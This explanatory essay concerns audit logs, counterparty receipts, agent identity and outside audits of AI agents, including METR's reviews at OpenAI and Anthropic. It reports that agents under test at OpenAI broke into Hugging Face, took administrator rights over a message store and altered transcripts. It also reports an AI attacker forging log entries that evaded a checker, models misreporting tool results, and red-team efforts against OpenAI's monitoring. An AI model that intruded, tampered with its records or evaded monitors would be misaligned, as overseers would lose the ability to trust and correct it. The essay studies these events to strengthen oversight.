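It is safer to keep personal data out of the permanent log from the start. The log would contain only a hash of each entry combined with a random value, and the operator would keep the entry and the random value in ordinary storage. To erase the entry, the operator deletes both. The hash stays in the tree, so the proofs for all other entries still work, but without the random value, nobody can use the hash to test guesses about the man's number.

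Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents separately and erase them by destroying keys. Deleting one entry's key is not enough, because the software derives each entry's key from a key shared by its batch, and anyone with the batch key can recreate the deleted one. The log also keeps a hash of the unencrypted contents, which someone could still use to test guesses unless the contents include a random number. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that their method satisfies the law.

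Crosby and Wallach offer another approach, in which the parties agree in advance which entries the operator may delete, such as those over a year old. The operator can then prove that it deleted nothing else. This suits routine clean-ups better than individual deletion requests, which nobody can predict.

Erasure can also destroy evidence the person needs. Entry 7 shows that the agent gave out the man's number, and he may want to complain about it. Before deleting its copy, the operator could give him the entry, the random number and the membership proof. He could then prove what the agent submitted, even though the operator no longer holds his data.

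### False entries and missing ones

Witnesses do not help if an entry was false from the start, because they never see the entries. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges a similar limit in NovaFabric, where whoever holds the signing key can seal a false record that no later check will detect. But the operator still has to commit to its account before it knows that the shop will complain. If the software wrote 40 in entry 3 and the manager then produces her own signed approval for 4, the operator cannot change the entry to match.

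An action that the software never recorded is harder to detect, because the remaining entries are still numbered without a gap and every proof is still valid. Sharif's paired entries can reveal a missing result, but only if the software recorded the start of the action. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder on attested hardware so that outsiders could check that the operator had not disabled it, but they have not built this.

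A receipt signed by the supplier could reveal a missing order, but the glassmaker's contact form issues no receipts.

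## Records and identities that the other side can check

Because the supplier writes the receipt, it could reveal an order missing from the operator's log, which no test of the log alone can do. Suppose the agent places one order on one Monday and logs it, then places two on another Monday and logs only the first. If the logged orders are the same, the logs are identical, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same conclusion about both days and will be wrong about one of them. Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this that also covers signed and witnessed logs.

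Commercial monitoring products collect their traces from the agent's software or the operator's systems, so a hijacked agent or a dishonest operator can change what the customer sees. Figuera wants the services that an agent calls to keep the record instead, because "the actor is not a reliable narrator of its own actions". He compares these services to notaries and court reporters, and to Apple's Find My network, in which passing iPhones report the position of a lost tag that has no internet connection of its own. *Right to History* argues that if people are entitled to see the data that others hold about them, they should also be entitled to "a complete, verifiable, tamper-evident record of every AI agent action" on their own computers.

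Unlike a notary, who has no stake in the contract, the supplier wants to be paid for 40 boxes, so the comparison is too generous in that respect.

### Testing a claim that everything is logged

An operator's claim that "every action is logged" is too vague to test. Under Zhao and colleagues' definition, a claim about an agent is auditable only if someone specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

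1. the policy and its version
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers
3. the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
4. the rule for deciding

A testable version for the shop would be "every order the agent placed with this supplier in November is in the operator's log". The auditor compares the operator's log with the supplier's receipts. The claim is false if the log lacks even one genuine order from the agent. It is true only if the receipts would show every order and each receipt has a matching log entry. Otherwise the auditor calls it undecidable and names the missing record.

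One missing order is enough to refute the claim, but matching orders support it only if the second record is complete. Zhao and colleagues therefore require an independent record that every relevant action must reach. The supplier's order system meets this condition for the supplier's own orders, but no such record exists for "every action". A payment company has records of purchases from all suppliers but not of contact forms. A gateway that carries all of the agent's traffic would record both, if the agent cannot bypass it. But if the operator runs the gateway, it is a check on the agent and not on the operator.

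Zhao and colleagues have not tested their method, but Dai and colleagues measured what a second record adds. They kept a ledger outside the harness, the software that runs an agent's tools and writes its log. The ledger recorded all traffic with the model, every process that started and every file that changed. A program then compared the ledger with the harness's log to find messages that the harness had omitted, invented or altered. In the strictest test, the researchers fixed the rules before the runs and blocked every route to the internet except through the ledger's recorder. The comparison caught 64 of 66 planted changes. It raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered logs, although it found real gaps in 15 of them.

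Readers who had only the log did much worse. In an earlier set of 115 altered logs, one AI model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the clean ones.

Dai and colleagues also gave an AI attacker the rules and asked it to add false messages that the comparison would miss. The attacker repeated sentences that the model had written elsewhere in the run, and all 35 attempts of this kind passed. A stricter comparison, in which each ledger entry could match only one log entry, stopped them. Anyone who compares receipts with a log needs the same rule, because otherwise one receipt could count as proof of two orders.

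The operator ran this ledger, so the ledger alone would not protect the shop from a dishonest operator. But in the strictest test, the model provider had stored its own copies of all 708 model calls, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. The runs were programming tasks of at most seven minutes, which are very different from a month of purchasing.

### How a receipt reaches the shop

Figuera's system, Sello, gets receipts to the shop without relying on the agent or the operator. It uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can read it.

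1. The shop creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one.
2. The issuer of the agent's access token, the credential that the agent shows to services, puts the shop's public key in the token and signs it.
3. The agent sends the supplier an order with the token.
4. The supplier checks the token, handles the order and writes a receipt. This contains the type of action, the time, the outcome, and hashes of the order and the reply.
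5. The supplier encrypts the receipt with the shop's key, signs it with its own key and adds it to a public log that has outside witnesses.
6. The shop searches the log for a hash of the token, checks the supplier's signature and the proof that the receipt is in the log, and decrypts the receipt.

The signed token includes the public key because otherwise a dishonest operator could substitute its own key, and the shop could not read its receipts.

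The receipt contains only a hash of the order, so the shop can use it to detect a discrepancy but not to see what differs. If the operator's log shows 4 boxes and the supplier received an order for 40, the hashes will not match, but the shop cannot read the number 40 from the receipt. It would have to ask the supplier or try likely quantities until one produces the same hash. Sello lets services add their own fields, so a supplier could include the quantity.

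A thief who steals the supplier's signing key can sign false receipts and backdate them. Sello therefore uses the time the public log accepted a receipt, not the date on the receipt. If the supplier cancels its key at noon on Wednesday, the shop rejects any receipt signed with that key that the log accepted at noon or later, but it still accepts forgeries logged before noon.

Creating and checking receipts takes little computing time. On a laptop, the median was 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to check one. Each receipt is just under half a kilobyte, and the shop could check 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds. Figuera used a simulated log, so these figures leave out the time needed to send a receipt over the internet, which the supplier could do after replying to the agent.

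The company that runs the public log might withhold some receipts. The shop can guard against this by downloading and searching the whole log, which takes a lot of resources, or by having suppliers post to several independent logs. A log's operator could also sign a statement that the log's answer is complete, but Sello does not support this yet.

In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the agent's own runtime signs a receipt for each tool call. The receipts expose a model that reports five search results when the tool returned three. But the operator usually controls the runtime, so a shop dealing with the agent would still be relying on the operator's word. Buyers therefore have reason to ask who signs a product's "receipts".

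Figuera admits that services have no reason yet to issue Sello receipts. He suggests that a law could require them, that payment systems could pay only sellers that issue them, or that customers could pay more for services that provide them. Tying receipts to payment looks the most practical for orders, because the supplier wants its £480, but it wouldn't cover the glassmaker's contact form, which involves no payment. In the meantime, ordinary order confirmations are a useful substitute if the supplier sends them to an address that neither the agent nor the operator controls. Most mail servers already sign outgoing messages for their domain, so a confirmation email is harder to forge than it looks.

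### Records on the user's own computer

If the shop runs the agent itself, no operator keeps a log. *Right to History* describes PunkGo, a program for this situation. The agent submits each action to PunkGo, which checks whether the agent has permission, holds the action for a person's approval if the rules require it, and records the action in a Merkle tree. PunkGo handled about 400 actions a second, far more than a purchasing agent needs. The proof that an entry belongs to a log of 10,000 entries was 448 bytes. A log of 100,000 entries was impractical to test because the software reloads the whole tree whenever it adds an entry.

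The promise of a complete record covers only permitted actions that the agent reports. The agent carries out a command itself and then reports the result to PunkGo, which checks the report's format but not its truth. PunkGo does not log the actions it refuses. In one test, the agent submitted 20 actions, and the log contained only the 15 permitted ones. A shop that suspected a hijacking would probably most want to see the 5 forbidden ones. The paper mentions logging refusals as a possible extension.

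The supplier has little reason to believe a log that the shop could rebuild on its own machine. PunkGo can export signed checkpoints, and a shop that wants to use its log as evidence against others should send those checkpoints to an outside witness from the start.

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user's software record requests and approvals, the agent record its decisions and actions, and each service record the request "as observed at the boundary, not as reported by the Agent". A shared identifier links these records, so an auditor can see at which point a number changed. The proposal is an Internet-Draft that was due to expire on 19 November 2026. It gives no role to bystanders such as the retired man.

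### A thousand orders and 1,003 receipts

Suppose the operator's log for November contains 1,000 orders to the supplier, and the shop holds 1,003 receipts. The totals differ by only three, but many more individual orders and receipts could be mismatched. An auditor would first check the signatures and discard duplicate copies of a receipt, then pair each remaining receipt with one log entry by order number.

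Suppose an auditor compares 1,003 receipts with 1,000 entries and 996 pair up. That leaves 7 receipts without entries and 4 entries without receipts, and the auditor has to explain all 11. If there had been 7 of each, the totals would have agreed, and a comparison of totals would have missed all 14 mismatches.

| Mismatch | Number | What the auditor finds | Did the log omit an order by the agent? |
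|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt without entry | 2 | The agent ordered just before midnight on 31 October, so the entries are in October's log | No |
| Receipt without entry | 1 | The manager placed the order herself through the agent's account | No |
| Receipt without entry | 3 | The software lost its connection, sent the orders again and logged each only once | Yes |
| Receipt without entry | 1 | An order for 500 boxes that nobody can explain | Undecidable so far |
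| Entry without receipt | 3 | The orders never reached the supplier | No |
| Entry without receipt | 1 | The supplier's receipt software was out of order | No |

The three repeated orders disprove the claim that the log is complete, even if the cause was innocent. The order for 500 boxes resembles Zhao and colleagues' example, in which the mail gateway recorded an email that the agent's log did not. The agent may have acted through a route that was not logged, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Only a further record of who sent the order can show which of these happened.

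The auditor also has to compare the contents of the 996 pairs. An entry for 4 boxes and a receipt for 40 can share an order number, and simply counting the pairs would not reveal the mismatch.

### When only some actions leave receipts

In this example the supplier issued receipts for nearly everything. Suppose instead that only 30% of the agent's actions produce receipts, because most services do not issue them, and that the log omits 10 actions. If each omitted action has a 30% chance of leaving a receipt, independently of the others, the chance that none of the 10 leaves a receipt is 0.7^10, or about 2.8%. In general, if a share *r* of actions produces receipts and the log omits *k* actions, this chance is (1 − *r*)^*k*.

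| Share of actions with receipts | 1 omission escapes | All of 3 escape | All of 10 escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 2.8% |
| 60% | 40% | 6.4% | 0.01% |

Even patchy receipts are therefore likely to expose an operator that habitually leaves things out, but they will often miss a single omission.

The calculation assumes that the omissions are independent, which they may not be. If all 10 involve the same service, receipts will expose either all of them or none, and the chance of exposing none rises from 2.8% to 70%. If a dishonest operator omits only actions at services that don't issue receipts, receipts will expose none of the omissions. A designer should ask which actions leave receipts, and give priority to those that cost the most money or are hardest to undo.

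### Who answers for the agent

A receipt for the 500 boxes shows what the supplier received but may not show who sent it. To find out, the supplier needs an agent identifier that refers to the right thing. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the identity of a trained model, of a configured agent, of a running process, and of the authority that a person or organisation has delegated. A developer investigating a fault needs to know the model, and a security team needs to know the process. The supplier mainly needs to know about the delegated authority, because a person or organisation has to pay the bill.

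Delegation is harder to trace when agents delegate to other agents. If the shop's agent asks a negotiating agent to place the order, the supplier may see only the negotiating agent. Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth, the usual standard for delegating access online, works well for a single delegation but not for a longer chain, and that no deployed standard can verify such a chain. Many firms lack something more basic, since only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities.

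An identifier is also useful only if someone responds to it. Chan and colleagues describe a regulator who receives reports of an agent running financial scams. The regulator could match the identifier on the payments to an agent card, then ask the operator to investigate or shut the agent down. The retired man needs something simpler, such as a public page where anyone can enter an identifier and get an address for complaints. The page would not have to name the shop.

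### Signed requests and payment mandates

Software that visits a website normally introduces itself with a user-agent string, a line of text that names the program. Any program can send any name. A signed web request is harder to fake. The Internet Engineering Task Force published a general standard for such signatures, HTTP Message Signatures, in 2024. Applied to the shop's agent, it could work like this:

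1. The operator publishes a public key on its own website.
2. The agent's software adds three things to each request: the address of that key, an expiry time and a signature.
3. The supplier's server fetches the key and checks the signature.

If the check succeeds, the request came from someone with the operator's private key. As with attestation, the signature should cover a hash of the order. Otherwise, someone could attach the signature to a different order until it expired. Anyone can register a website, so although the signature gives the supplier somewhere to send a complaint, it doesn't guarantee that a solvent company will answer.

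A payment mandate is a signed statement of what the agent may buy, like the limits that merchants must check under AP2. It is meant to show that the shop approved the order, which a signed request does not show. The manager might sign a mandate for "up to 50 boxes of preserving jars, at most £600, by Friday".

This is better evidence than a click on "confirm" in the agent's own chat window, as Zhao and colleagues explain. If a policy requires a person to approve each action, the approval has to cover the details that matter, such as the recipient or the quantity, and someone outside the agent's side must also record it. An IETF draft on agent identity, which they quote, also says that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". But the log fields it requires include the requested action without its details, so a log that recorded "place order" and no quantity would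 comply.

A mandate can cover a batch of orders, so the manager does not receive a stream of requests that she might approve without reading. But broader limits also let a hijacked agent spend more, and the manager's signature does not prove that she understood the mandate.

| Signed item | Who signs it | What it helps to prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment mandate | The shop's manager | The shop authorised orders within these limits | Whether the agent chose well |
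| Signed request | The operator's software | This order came from the operator's systems | Whether the shop approved it |
| Receipt | The supplier | The supplier acknowledged this order | Why the agent placed it |

Suppose an auditor finds that an order for 500 boxes is missing from an AI agent's log. If the order came with the operator's digital signature over its contents, it almost certainly came from the operator's software, and the log is incomplete. If the agent's orders normally carry that signature and this one does not, the auditor should find out who else had the account password.

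### Amazon and Perplexity

These methods work only if agents identify themselves, and a developer may have a commercial reason not to let them. Perplexity, an AI company, makes the browser Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon through a user's account. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Amazon told Perplexity before the release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products in the store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Perplexity accused Amazon of trying to suppress a rival product that threatened Amazon's advertising.

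On 9 March 2026 a district judge barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Amazon likely to win because Amazon itself had not authorised the access, whether or not its customers had. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order during the appeal and overturned it on 4 August. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the court found Amazon unlikely to succeed because Perplexity had not itself "accessed" Amazon's computers. The EFF, which had argued this in a brief to the court, holds that users access them when they operate the browser. The judges added that there was almost no case law on who is responsible for what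 an AI agent does.

The appeals court rejected another request from Amazon on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that server evidence contradicts, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon has also blocked Meta's Muse from its store. As of 21 September the lawsuit was continuing without an injunction.

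The August ruling depended on who accesses the store, so it did not settle whether a shopping agent must identify itself. If the user is the one who accesses it, a seller's complaint goes first to the user. The user may know much less than the developer about why the agent acted as it did, since the assistant depends partly on instructions from Perplexity's servers.

Amazon has a legitimate interest in knowing what is operating its customers' accounts. But it could use an agent's label to shut out a competitor as well as to trace the agent. To limit this, a rule could require agents to identify themselves and allow large stores to refuse them only for reasons such as fraud. Bechtold proposed something similar for attestation, and his objection to that proposal applies here too, because a store could easily invent a reason.

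### The costs of being identifiable

An identifier that never changes lets sellers combine what they know about the shop. Sello has a similar problem, although it encrypts its receipts. The unencrypted part of each receipt shows which service signed it and a hash of the agent's token. Every service the agent calls receives the token, so the supplier could compute the hash, search the public log for it and learn which of its rivals the shop has dealt with. Using a separate token for each supplier would prevent this, but the shop would have to keep every token to find its receipts.

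Identifiers could also differ for each counterparty, and the issuer could link them if a dispute required it. But the issuer would then know a lot about the shop's business. Chan and colleagues suggest data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide how others may use such information.

Whoever issues identifiers can refuse or cancel them. In Sello, one organisation signs the list of services' keys, and shops would reject receipts from any service left off the list. Figuera calls this a stopgap. Signed web requests do not need a central issuer, since each operator publishes its own key. As with attestation, though, a large marketplace could still shut out honest shops by accepting only the keys on its own list. Designers can limit the damage by requiring identifiers only for actions that matter, such as spending money or contacting strangers, and letting agents read public pages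 without them.

Counterparties may have reasons to lie. If a shop orders 4 boxes and the supplier ships 40 by mistake, the supplier could sign a receipt for 40. The shop can guard against this by accepting a receipt only if it matches a request that the operator's software signed. The supplier could also withhold an inconvenient receipt, such as one for a cancellation that arrived before it shipped the order. The operator's software should alert the manager whenever an expected receipt doesn't arrive, while there is still time to phone the supplier.

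The retired man has no receipt, token or key. He can use his phone's call history to find the glassmaker, who has the submitted form and perhaps a network address in his server's log. If the agent signed its request and the glassmaker kept the signature, they can trace the request to the operator. Otherwise, they may not be able to. The operator could make tracing much easier by having the agent add a line to every message it sends to a stranger, saying that an AI agent wrote it and giving a reference number and an address for complaints. The glassmaker could then read that line to the retired man the next time he called about jars.

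## Giving outside auditors access

A reference number gets the retired man's complaint to the operator, but he still has to take the operator's word for what its log contains. The operator has fair reasons not to hand the log over. The log contains the operator's standing instructions for the agent, which a competitor could copy, as well as the shop's prices and the names of other people the agent contacted. An outside auditor who has promised confidentiality can read the log and tell the man whether the operator's account is true.

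*An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information behind Anthropic's safety decisions could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company therefore shows the information to outside evaluators, who share evidence and their conclusions with the public.

The volume of transcripts is another obstacle. Those behind METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a review of an incident at OpenAI, often ran to many millions of tokens. Tokens are the word fragments that models process, and one million of them is about 750,000 English words, which would take 50 hours to read. Few bystanders have that much time or would know what to look for.

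Sharing records with an auditor also adds another place they can leak from. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of the organisation's access keys for public AI models in 2026 and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

### What each level of access can establish

The argument about how much access auditors need goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024). At the time, most outside auditors of leading models could only send the model questions and read its answers. The paper argued that this is too little, because such an auditor finds only the faults her questions happen to trigger. An auditor who can examine the model's internal workings can search much more efficiently for inputs that cause failures. She can also retrain a copy to find out whether the model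 lacks a dangerous ability or merely hides it. She can use training records and the company's own test results to decide where to look. To reduce the risk of leaks, the company can require her to run the tests through a restricted interface or in a secure room.

Questioning the model is also not enough to audit an agent, because the answers show what the model does now, while a complaint is usually about something the agent did earlier. To investigate the complaint, the auditor needs records. The table shows what she could learn about the shop's purchasing agent at each level of access.

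| Access | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics, such as orders and complaints per month | Trends, and whether published figures agree with each other | Whether anyone counted correctly |
| A sample of transcripts without names and prices | How common a frequent fault is, if the auditor draws the sample | Rare faults, and faults in the missing details, such as overspending |
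| Full transcripts | What the agent did and the reasoning it wrote down, as far as the record is sound | What the agent would have done in other circumstances |
| Full transcripts and the ability to query the same model | Whether changing one detail, such as the text of a web page, changes the agent's behaviour | How training produced the behaviour, or how the company handled warnings |
| Access like an employee's, to staff, systems and training records | Whether the company searched properly and what it did about the results | Anything that the company never recorded |

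Suppose an operator's agents ran 10,000 times and an auditor reads 300 of those runs at random. If 1% of runs had a fault, the chance that all 300 would be clean is about 5% (0.99^300), so a clean sample is good evidence that the fault rate is below 1%. But if only one run went wrong, the sample has a 97% chance of missing it. These calculations don't apply if the operator picks the 300 runs.

Accurate summaries can still mislead. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators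 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, a criticism nobody could have made from the public version.

Outside auditors with access like an employee's can also test the monitoring itself by trying to get past it. This can reveal weaknesses they would not find by reading only what the monitor flagged. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents. They found several new weaknesses.

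### Six days at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate after agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and published their findings on 26 August.

The agreement limited the reviewers to seven questions. Six were about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs. The reviewers also did not examine how training had produced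 the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI set a review period that ended on 13 July, although agents compromised more of the company's own systems after that date.

Some of the access came late. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit at the end of July. For that visit and a second one in early August, the reviewers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The reviewers noted that this set was incomplete. In mid-August the company invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, found with a simple search for agents that had used their main communication channel. The two sets overlapped and totaled about 1,300 transcripts. METR says both return visits substantially deepened the reviewers' understanding and led them to revise the report. If the review had ended on schedule, it would have depended on a small selection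 made by the company under review.

The reviewers also tested whether the larger set of transcripts was complete. They took 100 of the agents' messages at random from a copy of the channel and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. But many transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, so the set covered only a bit over 90% of the agents' activity. The copy of the channel was not entirely reliable, because agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored the messages before OpenAI made the copy.

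The reviewers could not query the main model in the incident, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. They had to request data from the company because they could not search its systems themselves, though they did speak with nine of its researchers. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the reviewers had to reconstruct the times. The review fell well short of the standard METR had set a month earlier when, as The Decoder reported, it called for outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

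Nobody could read 1,300 such transcripts in six days, so the reviewers delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that about 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on. The analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The reviewers saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but could not rule it out. To avoid shared blind spots, an auditor in this position should have a second model from another company repeat part of the work. An open-weight model could do this without any transcript leaving the building.

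The agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, although every alteration the reviewers found was small. An auditor who receives full transcripts should therefore still ask whether the agent could have edited them. In October METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

### The charge that the review was not independent

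METR took no payment for the review, but the reviewers used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, and it withheld some context about how it had trained and used the main model. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private report contained more than 100. The reviewers made some changes in response to OpenAI's comments on emphasis and tone. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text says so.

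Critics objected that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. One critic praised the reviewers' work, but wanted OpenAI to give a neutral body the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. The critic thought legislators should consider requiring this after serious incidents if companies would not agree to it.

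The reviewers concede part of this in a footnote. While drafting the report and negotiating redactions, they knew it might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and this influenced some of their judgement calls. They still stand by their claims and conclusions. They add that OpenAI answered their questions openly, supplied further data when asked, and set a strong precedent by involving them while its own investigation was under way.

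The footnote supports the critics' case better than anything they wrote, because it shows that wanting a future invitation can affect a report even if the company makes no threats. It casts less doubt on the factual findings, which rest on more than a thousand transcripts and include much that embarrassed OpenAI. The review is good evidence of what the agents did that week, but not of whether OpenAI's safeguards or repairs were adequate, because the agreement excluded both. A reader who saw only the words "independent investigation" could easily miss this.

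### Terms from October 2026

METR published its approach to risk assessment on 14 October 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published three weeks later, explains its transparency rule. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR states that the review describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

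The rule lets readers know that something is missing from a report and roughly how much it matters, as a tombstone does in a log. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of what is important. For this review, that judgement was at least informed, because METR had read the private version of Anthropic's report and extensive other non-public data.

A day after METR published its approach, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms. Six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally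 privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

These terms are much better than OpenAI's in August, which covered "any non-public information", or nearly everything an auditor learns on site. With a fixed list, auditors know beforehand what they can publish. But six people can read only a small part of a collection like the 481 million transcripts Anthropic searched in September, so they too will depend on automated searches. They should at least design some of these searches themselves.

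Auditors may also never see the records of an agent like the shop's. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to give evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees, but makes an exception for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. The exception is reasonable, since the shop never agreed to let METR read its correspondence. But because of it, an auditor inside the developer can learn a great deal about the model and still be unable to help the retired man with his complaint. Two techniques let an operator show part of a record, or prove something about it, without showing the rest.

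### Showing one person only his own entries

The simpler technique is selective disclosure. The operator's log is a Merkle tree, and an outside witness holds its checkpoints. One entry, which records that the agent submitted a form to the glassmaker's website, has fields for the date, the website, the phone number, the shop's name and the goods. The retired man needs to see only the first three, and the shop may want to keep the others private.

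1. When the software writes the entry, it hashes each field separately, together with a random number of its own, and then hashes the five results together.
2. When the man complains, the operator gives him the first three fields with their random numbers. For the other two it gives him only the hashes.
3. His software hashes the three fields, adds the two hashes and calculates the hash of the whole entry.
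4. It then uses the membership proof to check that the entry belongs to the log that the witness saw.

A changed phone number or date would break the match, and the random numbers keep the man from guessing the shop's name.

This proves that the entry is genuine but not that it is the only one about him. The agent may have given his number to four other websites. To show that he has seen every entry, the operator can keep a second tree as an index, sorted by a code for each person. Suppose the codes run 12, 31, 47, 47, 58, and the man's code is 47. The operator shows him both entries marked 47, along with the codes on either side, 31 and 58, and proves that the four are next to each other in the tree. Because the index is sorted, any other entry marked 47 would also have to be between 31 and 58, so there are only two.

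An auditor is still useful here. The operator has to generate the codes with a secret key, because plain hashes of phone numbers are easy to guess, and someone must check that it gave the man the right code. Someone must also check that the index is complete. The auditor can test this by picking log entries at random and checking that the index includes each person they mention. She needs access to only a sample of the log for this, and the man doesn't need even that.

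### Proving a fact without showing the record

Sometimes the other side needs to know a fact about many entries but has no right to see any of them. Suppose the supplier sells to the shop on credit and wants to confirm that the agent has ordered no more than £1,000 of goods this week from all its suppliers combined, but the shop does not want to reveal what it buys from the others.

The operator can first publish a commitment to each order, a number that fixes the amount without revealing it. In a small example, the operator raises 2 to the power of the amount in hundreds of pounds, raises 3 to the power of a secret random number, multiplies the results, and publishes the remainder after dividing by 23. For an order of £400 with the secret number 2, the product is 2⁴ × 3² = 144, so the commitment is 6. For an order of £300 with the secret number 3, the product is 2³ × 3³ = 216, so the commitment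 is 9.

At the end of the week, the operator tells the supplier that the total was £700 and that the secret numbers add up to 5. The supplier multiplies the two commitments, 6 and 9, to get 54, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. It then calculates 2⁷ × 3⁵ = 31,104, which also leaves a remainder of 8. The total therefore fits the commitments, and the supplier hasn't seen either order. With numbers this small, the operator could easily find a false total that also fits, so real systems use enormous ones.

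The operator could avoid revealing even the total by using a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, it could prove that the total was under £1,000 without giving the figure. It could also prove that no single amount was negative, which matters because a made-up order for minus £500 would hide £500 of real spending. With *Bulletproofs*, a method that Bünz, Bootle and colleagues published in 2018, a proof that a hidden number lies in a given range takes up less than 700 bytes, and an ordinary computer can produce it in a fraction of a second.

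Proving that a particular model produced a particular reply takes far more computation, because the proof has to cover billions of calculations inside the model. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang needed up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) still reports proof times of minutes per query. At ten minutes each, proving the 20 model calls in one purchasing run would take more than three hours. An operator that had kept the exact inputs might do this for a few disputed replies, but not for every order of jars. Attestation can support a similar claim far faster, but it requires trusting the chip maker.

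Neither kind of proof reveals an order missing from the log, so the supplier would still need an auditor, or receipts from the other suppliers, to show that the list of orders is complete.

### Who chooses, pays, dismisses and publishes

An auditor with full access may still hold back if the audited company controls her job. The two METR arrangements differ mainly in who controls publication.

| Decision | OpenAI, August 2026 | Anthropic, from October 2026 |
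|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | OpenAI and METR, by agreement | Anthropic and METR, by agreement |
| Who pays? | METR's donors, though OpenAI provided free use of its models | METR's donors, though AI companies have given it access and free use of models |
| Who can end the access? | OpenAI, since it was by invitation | Anthropic, since it is voluntary |
| Who decides what appears? | METR, but OpenAI could remove anything non-public | METR, but Anthropic can remove material in preset categories |

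A company that chooses its own auditor can choose a friendly one. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties this close would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The terms Anthropic announced a month after the essay appeared address part of the complaint, but not METR's social ties. Other critics distrust the evaluators' outlook. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible and has long worried about AI.

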